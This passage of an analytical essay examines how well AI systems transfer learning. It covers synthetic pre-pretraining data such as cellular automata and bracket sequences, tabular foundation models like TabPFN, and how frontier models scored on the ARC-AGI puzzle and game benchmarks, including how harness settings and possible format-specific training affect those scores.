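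A newer robot model may have avoided the usual trade-off. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that a single model from Physical Intelligence can make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without further training for each task. They say it matches models that the company had specialised for individual tasks with reinforcement learning. It also folded T-shirts with a robot, although its training data contained no examples of that robot folding. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate, which the company says is as good as experienced human operators achieved when they first tried the task by controlling that robot remotely.

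This is a good example of transfer between bodies, but not of transfer to an unfamiliar skill, since the model had learned folding from other robots. The comparison with specialised models is also less independent than it appears, because Ai and colleagues trained the general model partly on recordings of robots that reinforcement learning had already improved. The general model may therefore have learned some of its skill from specialists. If so, the comparison shows that one network can hold many specialised skills without losing performance, which is compatible with either hypothesis.

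### What spending on expert data shows

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the market for training data as evidence that transfer is weak. He describes suppliers hiring people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write exemplary market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who provide examples, write scoring guides and explain their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. If learning one office skill helped much with the next, companies shouldn't have to keep paying for so much specialised work.

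Buying expert data can be profitable even if it improves a model only slightly, because a company can apply what the model learns across billions of sessions. Patel himself accepts that training can be extremely inefficient and still profitable. The spending therefore shows that expert data improves the model enough to cover the cost, but not how well the model would have done with transfer alone.

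Barnett's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose a company has a fixed budget to divide between pre-training and fine-tuning data for one task. At the best division, moving a dollar from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. It follows from the formula that

spending on fine-tuning data ÷ spending on pre-training = β/(α·s),

where s is the first term in the brackets as a share of the whole bracket. As pre-training increases, that term shrinks and the ratio rises. The table applies the fitted values to three amounts of pre-training, starting with the 300 billion tokens that Pythia had.

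| Pre-training at the best division | Ratio for the fictional encyclopedia | Ratio for mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 9 | 0.4 |
| 3 trillion tokens | 48 | 1.9 |
| 30 trillion tokens | 250 | 11 |

The mathematics papers have the smallest transfer gap of the five collections. With as much pre-training as Pythia had, the company should spend less than half as much on fine-tuning data as on pre-training. But if it can afford 30 trillion tokens, it should spend 11 times as much on fine-tuning data as on pre-training, even though the gap is the same. These ratios go far beyond what Barnett tested, and his results don't rule out a gap of zero for mathematics, in which case the ratio would stay at about 0.08. Still, the ratios show that a company with a large budget could reasonably spend heavily on expert data even if transfer were good.

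The reply only partly answers Patel's argument, because it explains why companies are willing to pay for so many examples but not why the examples keep helping. A lawyer who already writes contracts well would soon stop improving if she studied hundreds of examples of a slightly different contract. If models transferred what they know as well as she does, extra examples would stop being worth buying much sooner.

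However, some of the purchased data may supply information that no learner could work out. A scoring guide might explain what one type of client expects from a report, which a new employee would also need to be told. Companies may also want a model to handle rare cases more reliably than most employees do, and the last errors are usually the most expensive to remove.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on expert data for different numbers of skills, then counting how many examples each copy needs to learn a new one. If a copy that had learned 50 skills needed nearly as many examples as a copy that had learned none, Patel would be right that little transfers. If it needed far fewer, the heavy spending would mostly reflect how valuable small improvements are. Rising scores on many benchmarks at once wouldn't be enough to show transfer, because a company may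 have bought data for each subject the benchmarks cover.

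## Can training on artificial data teach a model to learn faster in real domains?

When training on English helps a network learn Python, we can't easily tell whether the network carried over English words or something more general. Researchers can avoid this problem by first training a network on artificial data, made of abstract symbols that follow randomly chosen rules and contain no words or facts about the world. If the network then learns English faster, what it carried over must be general. Experiments also have to rule out the possibility that the early training taught the network nothing useful and only left its weights in a better state for further training.

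### From cellular automata to English

In a cellular automaton, every cell of a grid changes at each step according to a rule that depends only on the cell and its neighbours. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used such grids to prepare language models for ordinary text:

1. They filled a grid of 12 by 12 cells with random digits.
2. They gave a tiny neural network random weights and used it as the rule. It looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and picks the cell's next digit. It has only about 600 weights, which never change.
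3. They ran the rule for dozens of steps and wrote out the grids one after another, with each block of four cells as one token.
4. They compressed the result with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size. This removed grids that froze or soon repeated themselves.
5. They started again with a new rule and a new grid, until they had 164 million tokens from something like 100,000 rules.
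6. They trained a language model to predict the next token in these sequences. Then they replaced the parts tied to the automaton's vocabulary and trained the model normally on web text, mathematics or code.

Since every sequence has its own rule, memorising old sequences doesn't help the model. It has to work out the rule from the first few grids and apply it to the next ones.

The table covers models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity expresses a model's average uncertainty about the next token as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. In the middle column, the early training used ordinary web text instead of the same amount of data from automata.

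| Main training data | No early training | Web text first | Automata first | Improvement over no early training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 14.69 | 13.82 | 5.7% |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 8.14 | 7.70 | 5.1% |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 4.2% |

Training on automata first still gave a 5% better result when the comparison model started with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, ten times as much early training. Depending on the model and the text, models trained on automata needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match the final perplexity of a model without early training. The largest saving came from a model with 3 billion parameters and 98 billion tokens of text. At 1.6 times fewer, it would have reached that perplexity after about 61 billion tokens, so each automaton token saved more than 200 tokens of text. Each token of early training on English saved much less than one token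 of Python. But the figure for automata is inflated because the learning curve is nearly flat by this stage.

Gains on reasoning tests were smaller or less consistent. With 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but fell slightly with one.

To find out what the models had carried over, Lee and colleagues reset different parts of them to random values before the main training. Language models alternate between attention layers, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Resetting the attention layers hurt performance most for both text and code. Keeping the automaton-trained feed-forward layers made almost no difference for code and hurt performance for text.

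Training on the automata had also produced induction heads, the parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. About one attention head in five passed a test for this behaviour, compared with one in a hundred in untrained networks. Ordinary training produces such heads only after billions of tokens of text. The compact hypothesis would lead us to expect a lookup method like this, which helps with prose, mathematics and code but contains no facts about any of them.

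### Does the gain survive a better baseline?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement. They then changed a single setting, the size of the random numbers that represent each token before training starts. With numbers one-fiftieth as large, the model trained without automata improved by 9%, and training on automata first no longer made any difference.

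Lee and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation. They gave fresh networks weights with the same overall statistics as a network trained on automata. This lowered perplexity only from 17.83 to 17.77, while training on automata lowered it to 16.32. But this doesn't test whether ordinary training had a good starting point. A 9% improvement on 17.83 would give about 16.2, slightly better than the result from training on automata.

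Stern and colleagues didn't look for the best number of automaton tokens in the new setting, so this comparison may slightly understate the benefit of automata. They tuned both methods in another experiment, which added artificial data to a fixed amount of text. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child encounters, training first on automata beat even the best baseline. So did training first on nested brackets, in which each closing bracket has to match an earlier opening one. With one billion tokens, the advantage disappeared.

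This suggests that artificial data can teach a model something useful about prediction, but that a model with enough text learns it anyway. When total computation was fixed, using some of it on artificial data never improved predictions of text. With only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better. That matters to a company deciding how to use its computing power, but training on artificial data still reduced the amount of text needed.

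The models also lost much of what they had learned. Their predictions of automata, brackets or code began to worsen as soon as the main training on text started. Keeping 5% of the early material in every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve their predictions of text.

Larger experiments give a more favourable result. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly using brackets as the artificial data. One model with 3 billion parameters, trained first on brackets, averaged 62.3 on ten tests after 63 billion tokens of text. The same model without brackets averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. About one billion tokens of brackets therefore replaced at least 21 billion tokens of text. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was only 0.6 points, though it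 was positive at every stage of training. Starting with additional ordinary text instead of brackets gave little benefit, so the extra training doesn't explain the gain.

However, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their comparisons only once and, as Stern and colleagues point out, didn't vary the starting weights. The two groups also focused on different measures, one on how well models predict text and the other on test scores. The gain at the larger scale will remain uncertain until someone repeats those experiments with better starting weights.

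Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that brackets help because nested brackets teach a model about nested grammar. They compared models trained with and without brackets in 12 combinations of model size and training text. Only one combination showed a stable gain in judging grammar. The models got better at repeating a list of words from earlier in the text in all 12, and this gain was stable in seven. Automata helped about as much as brackets, and both require a model to find one particular earlier position. Training on a task that only required removing duplicates from a list lowered the average test score by 7.2 points. If brackets help by teaching models to find earlier text, the models gained one widely useful skill rather than a general principle of learning.

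### Training on random programs

Automata and brackets are narrow families of patterns that people selected. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used a much wider family, the output of random computer programs. If a computer runs random bits as its program, its output contains patterns in the proportions that Solomonoff induction assigns to them. A network that predicted this output as well as possible would behave like Solomonoff's ideal predictor without running every program.

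Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs written in a language with seven instructions. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Larger networks predicted the output better. When tested on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, transformers trained on the random programs showed a small increase in accuracy. In related experiments with simpler data sources, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences four times as long.

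They also note that random programs are unlikely to resemble the tasks people care about. A random program could in principle print a Shakespeare play, but the chance is too small for anyone ever to see it happen. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how much this matters for a network that only approximates the ideal predictor. Suppose a source makes up one millionth of the training mixture. The ideal predictor's total squared error on that source is at most about 14. For a network whose total loss on the mixture is just 0.01 bits worse than the ideal, the bound rises to about 11,000, and for some sources the error can be of that order. Averaged over the whole mixture, the extra error is only about 0.01. A network can therefore score almost perfectly in training and still fail on something rare, and nearly every real subject is rare among random programs. Training more often on sources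 that resemble the target would reduce the problem.

Some limits also remain however much a model is trained. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal method's optimality properties. This is consistent with Legg's theorem that every program fails on some computable sequence. The guarantee for approximate predictors can therefore apply to real networks only on sequences of limited length.

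Good predictions also don't show that a network has learned anything like Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor will use visible patterns, whether or not it evaluates programs that could have produced them.

Other work makes the artificial data richer rather than more varied. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) passes random noise through repeated random computations and shows that, under controlled conditions, each pass can make the data more useful for training. Lee and colleagues report that early training on the output of random networks also made later fine-tuning faster.

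### Artificial tables

The clearest success so far is with tables. A hospital might have a table with a row for each patient and columns such as age and blood pressure, and want to predict which new patients will need surgery. Usually, people train a new model on each table. TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial tables, needs no further training. It takes as input the rows of past patients, including whether they needed surgery, along with the new patient's row, and predicts in a single pass whether the new patient will need surgery.

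*TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of artificial tables used to train TabPFN at about 130 million. Each comes from a randomly drawn system of causes and effects, in which some quantities depend on others through random formulas with some noise. A few of the quantities become columns, and the network learns to predict one of them from the rest. As training continues, its predictions approach

prediction = sum over all systems of (prediction if that system is real) × (probability of that system, given the labelled rows).

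This is the same kind of average as in Solomonoff induction, but over systems of causes instead of programs. TabPFN never calculates it directly, because there are far too many possible systems.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues reported that the second version of TabPFN beat all previous methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that language models adapted to read tables do worse than models like TabPFN when a table has enough labelled rows, even though the language models were trained on a great deal of text about the real world. However, *Shaping the Prior* (2026) still describes combinations of decision trees, an older method, as the dominant baseline. It also notes that TabPFN's second version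 changed both the network and the artificial tables, so nobody can tell how much of its improvement came from the tables.

Table size is one limit on TabPFN. *Systematic Study of Proton, Two-Proton, Alpha, and Cluster Radioactivity Half-Lives* (2026), which uses TabPFN to study radioactive decay, describes the model as suited to at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For n rows and m columns, the computation grows in proportion to n²m + nm², so with 100 columns, going from 10,000 rows to a million would take about 10,000 times as much computation. Newer versions can handle larger tables, and *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains that a related model, TabICL, does so by condensing each row into one token before comparing rows.

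*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes models trained only on artificial tables, states that the method works well to the extent that a real table resembles the artificial ones. If the relationships in a real table change over time, for example, a model may need artificial tables in which they also change. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about TabPFN, whose estimates of its own uncertainty depend on the training tables its designers chose and so may be wrong for other kinds of tables.

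### Generated worlds

Researchers have tried the same idea with agents that act. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. DeepMind later trained Adaptive Agent in a second version of XLand, which added hidden rules about how objects interact. The agent gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment in the first trial and use what it finds in the next. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that the agent adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do.

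Those tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the result shows fast learning within one family of artificial tasks, not in a real domain. DeepMind's later agent SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, plays commercial video games and acts in newly generated worlds. But it is built on Gemini, a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its performance can't show what artificial experience teaches by itself.

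### How much did the designers put in?

All of these generators contain some knowledge about the real world. TabPFN's artificial tables imitate features of real ones, such as uneven noise and a mixture of numbers and categories. Lee and colleagues found that web text, which gzip shrinks to 60–70% of its size, benefited most from automata that compress poorly. Code, which shrinks to about 32%, benefited most from automata that shrink to 30–40%. The best generator was therefore one matched to the target. Random programs contain the least knowledge about the real world, and they gave only a small amount of transfer.

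This objection is weaker than it seems, because every learner needs some assumptions. The compact hypothesis depends on how many a learner needs and how widely they apply. The assumption that most columns depend on a few others, with some noise, can be described briefly and isn't specific to patients or atomic nuclei. It is a small prior, like the rules about objects that made the game-playing agent EMPA efficient.

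Two other facts count against reading TabPFN's success as evidence of a simple general learner. First, people did much of the work before the model saw the table, by deciding which quantities to measure and which one to predict. Second, developers keep adding assumptions about what real tables look like. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and describes how newer models use increasingly diverse generators. Real-TabPFN has the same network design as the version it started from but classifies better because its developers continued its training on real tables, so the artificial tables had evidently left out something useful.

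In language, even the most favourable figure is a 1.6-fold saving, far too little to close the gap between models and children. This is partly because artificial data cannot supply vocabulary or facts. Perplexity rises with every name and date that a model fails to predict, so a large improvement in general ability could look small. The lack of reliable gains in grammar is harder to explain this way, because the grammar tests use short sentences and need hardly any knowledge of the world.

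## How quickly do frontier models learn tasks designed to be new?

To measure how fast a system learns, researchers need a task it hasn't already learned. Such tasks are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public internet. François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence accounts for priors and experience, has tried to create them by designing puzzles and games that nobody could study in advance. The AI systems of the day failed at each set when it was released. Systems took about five years to succeed on the first set and about six months on the latest.

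### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, but a chess program may contain what its programmers learned. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. For each task, his formula multiplies the skill the system reaches by the value people place on the task and by

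generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

It then averages the results over all the tasks, after weighting each possible course of training by its probability. The three quantities in the fraction all relate to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system doesn't yet have, as a multiple of the program's length. If the system fails to absorb something, the same information counts again next time.
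- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that neither the starting state nor the simplest rule for the training cases supplies.

Here are three invented learners that reach the same skill.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Value of the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Prepared in advance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

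Both learners score badly, the slow one because it needs to see everything four times and the prepared one because it had little left to work out.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a system has seen that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits may be "true above zero", which fails if the next point, −0.1, turns out to be true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. He concludes that a program must be longer to be ready for an uncertain future. This seems to contradict the principle behind minimum description length, but the shorter rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false.

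Chollet's formula for intelligence doesn't measure how simple the learner is. It controls only for prior knowledge about the world and treats learning strategies as part of intelligence, so a system with a thousand learning strategies could score as high as a system with one. Chollet thinks the human mind is probably neither a collection of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles assume only what some psychologists call core knowledge, which includes basic ideas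 about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry.

Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but a single row is enough to show how they work. In this invented example, digits stand for colours and 0 marks an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2 0 0 0 8 | 0 0 0 2 8 |
| Example 2 | 0 8 0 0 0 2 | 0 8 2 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 2 0 8 0 0 | 0 2 8 0 0 |
| Test | 0 2 2 0 0 0 8 | ? |

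"Move the 2 towards the 8 until they touch" fits all three examples. "Move the 2 three places" fits only the first two, and "move the 2 to the right" fails on the second. The test row has two 2s, which none of the examples covers. A program that moves a single cell would get it wrong, while most people see the pair as one object and slide it across, giving 0 0 0 0 2 2 8. The examples don't prove that this is right, so the solver has to assume that touching cells of one colour belong together.

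### How the first two tests fell

The first public competition took place in 2020. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, the winning entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching over programs. It tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one combination turned every example input into its output. Such a search soon becomes too long, because 100 operations can form 10,000 sequences of two but 100 million sequences of four.

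In 2024, test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5%. This method fine-tunes a pre-trained network on a puzzle's examples before the network attempts that puzzle, so each puzzle gets its own set of weights. Late that year, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the later progress to refinement loops. A system proposes a rule, checks it against the examples, and revises it if it fails. Reasoning models do something similar in words. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 used 138,000.

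The Foundation introduced harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each puzzle combines several rules, and people take about five minutes on it instead of 30 seconds. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for language models without extended reasoning and single-digit scores for reasoning systems, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The table shows how scores rose on both tests. The systems were not all tested on the same hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

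| Year | System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Search over hand-written operations | 20% | |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | Test-time training | 53.5% | |
| 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | Artificial puzzles and test-time training | | 24% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software from Poetiq | Repeated refinement | | 54% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Long reasoning | 97.5% | 90.4% |

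The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Poetiq's refinement software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31, while NVARC's much smaller model cost $0.20 per puzzle.

More pre-training alone didn't cause this. The Foundation says that in March 2026, language models without extended reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. That is moderate evidence for simplicity in the first sense, because "propose, check and revise" is a short recipe that works on many puzzles. But the recipe needs good proposals, and in the successful systems, large trained networks provided them.

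Developers had probably also prepared their models for the format. While working on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the standard ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The Foundation takes this as a sign that ARC data is well represented in the model. It believes frontier models were trained on a great many similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended this. A developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times.

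The colours are weak evidence of training on that scale, since a model could have learned them from public discussions of ARC. The general worry is still reasonable, because Chollet chose puzzles in 2019 that he thought would be hard to generate artificially, and NVARC won a competition in 2025 partly by generating such puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not. This overstates the difference, since the human players Dubey and colleagues tested were also much slower when they couldn't use what they knew about objects.

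### Solvers with almost no training

Some very small networks do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and no pre-training, yet it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest description of the grids, which consists mainly of the bits that specify some hidden numbers for the network to work from and the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes. A network that has found the rule makes few mistakes, so its description is short. The trained network then fills in the missing grid.

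The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and scores 45%. It keeps a draft answer and separate working notes, and updates both up to 16 times. Chollet and colleagues also gave an honourable mention to *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), in which Keya Hu and colleagues treat each grid as a picture. They trained a small vision transformer only on ARC data, then trained it further on each test puzzle. Several such networks combined scored 60.4%, more than the best competition score of 2024.

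On these puzzles, CompressARC is simple in the first three senses, because it has a short description, uses one method and needs almost no learned content. Of the practical methods that have worked on the test, it is also the closest to Solomonoff induction. Its success supports the idea that a preference for short descriptions can replace a lot of data.

This result doesn't show how much knowledge other tasks require, however, because Chollet designed the puzzles to need only core knowledge. The small solvers also have some of that knowledge built in. For example, CompressARC's network treats colours as interchangeable, and a vision transformer starts from the layout of an image. None of these programs could learn French, so none is a general learner of the kind the compact hypothesis describes. They also do poorly when puzzles combine several rules. On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scores 4% and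 the Tiny Recursive Model scores 8%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys on the keyboard, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and *Schema* (2026) notes that later levels are harder and recombine the mechanics of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so a player can't rely on everyday knowledge, such as knowing that a key opens a door.

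The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. The model's score for the level is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

up to a limit slightly above the human level. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that exploratory moves therefore reduce the score quadratically. Restarting a level counts as an action too, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), but private reasoning costs nothing.

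Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model that completes the first four levels using twice as many actions as a human scores 10/15 × 25%, or about 17%, so a model can complete most of a game and still get a low score.

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public to test candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. This selection favours people, because the designers revised any game that people found too confusing but had no corresponding rule for games that confused machines.

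The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This test is lenient. If each solution takes 1,000 lines and 900 of those are the same in both, a joint program needs 1,100 lines, or 55% of the combined length. The games would count as distinct even though most of what a player must know is common to both. The designers did, however, make the private games cover different mechanics from the public ones, with limited overlap.

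### From 0.50% to 99.9%

At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a score of 0.25% from an earlier version of the paper, which used a stricter human baseline.) Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. After that, scores rose quickly. The middle column shows results with the Foundation's common harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it can keep from one move to the next.

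| Model | Common harness | OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The gap between the columns comes mainly from how much the model could remember. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The 38.3% is nearly five times the 7.8%, but OpenAI titled its own account *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

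ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results in both harnesses. The Standard harness lets every model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in this harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. TNW also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

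Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). This fits the explanation based on memory, because with hidden reasoning switched off, the model may have done more of its thinking in the visible notes, which it could keep.

The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's, because all the models run under the same conditions. The other harness is better for comparing a model with a person, because it seems closer to the human test, in which players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers, but he rejects harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 or given knowledge of its format.

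Custom software (a harness) from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, but left it at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the models could already perceive the grids well enough, and that hand-made strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. Success on one game can't rule out that perception limits performance on the others. If the paper is right, part of the rise in scores comes from models reading grids better rather than learning faster.

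### How fast is Astra?

Astra learns these games faster than people do, by the test's own measure. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The Foundation did not choose these people for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they have worked out its mechanics. It had expected models to need many more exploratory actions than people even once they could win.

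Counting actions leaves out the thinking between them, just as counting real play leaves out an Atari program's simulated practice. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses. Prices are only a rough guide to computation and tend to fall, but the result is clearly stronger evidence of efficient use of experience than of simplicity in the fourth sense.

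Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves it planned. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

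This looks like a general learner building specialists as it needs them, but it doesn't show that the general part is simple. Astra runs on a huge trained network, and it may have learned from human code how to write a route-finder or a simulator. An ensemble with many programming techniques could produce the same behaviour.

### Were the games still new?

The private games were new to the models in the sense that developers could not look them up. ARC Prize warns of a small risk of leakage, because testing a company's model means sending the games through its systems. It guards a third set of 55 games more closely, but uses them for a competition in which entries run offline on a single graphics processor, so large commercial models can't take part.

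The type of game was no longer new, because the Foundation had released early examples in July 2025 and 25 public games the following March. In Chollet's formula, practice on similar games increases the priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty, so the same final score represents less efficient learning. The Foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

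The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and suggests that targeted examples and reinforcement learning may explain part of its improvement, though there is no evidence that it trained on the exact games. Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offers a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

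Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one type of game. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain why the newer model fell behind the older one, but a single game is weak evidence, and results from Witness can't show what Anthropic used for training. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many puzzle games could improve a model's reasoning about puzzle games in general.

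Preparation can't account for everything Astra did, because it still had to discover the rules of each private game, and it did so with fewer actions than most successful human players. This is good evidence that a finished system can learn quickly within a family of related tasks. The human players were also prepared, by childhood and often by other games, but they had no chance to practise on thousands of similar games, and we don't know whether Astra did.

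Outside the ARC series, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) compared 517 people with three frontier models on 43 small grid worlds. Players first explored a world without a goal, then had to predict hidden events, plan a route to a target or detect a change in the rules. People did better than the models, and extra computation helped the models in only some of the worlds. The result is dated because all three models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and no comparable result exists for Astra.

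Newer models need different tests because a score of 99.9% leaves little room for improvement. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the company says is much better at controlling robots, even on tasks the model was never explicitly trained for. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while its predecessor scored 27.6% and Astra 29.8%. So Astra, despite its near-perfect record on unfamiliar grid games, was not comparably skilled at moving a robot's arms. But a learner with one efficient method for everything might also do badly at first and improve quickly with practice, and RoboDojo scores would not show that improvement because they measure only the skill a model already has.

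## Do abilities on different tasks rise together, and what would that show?

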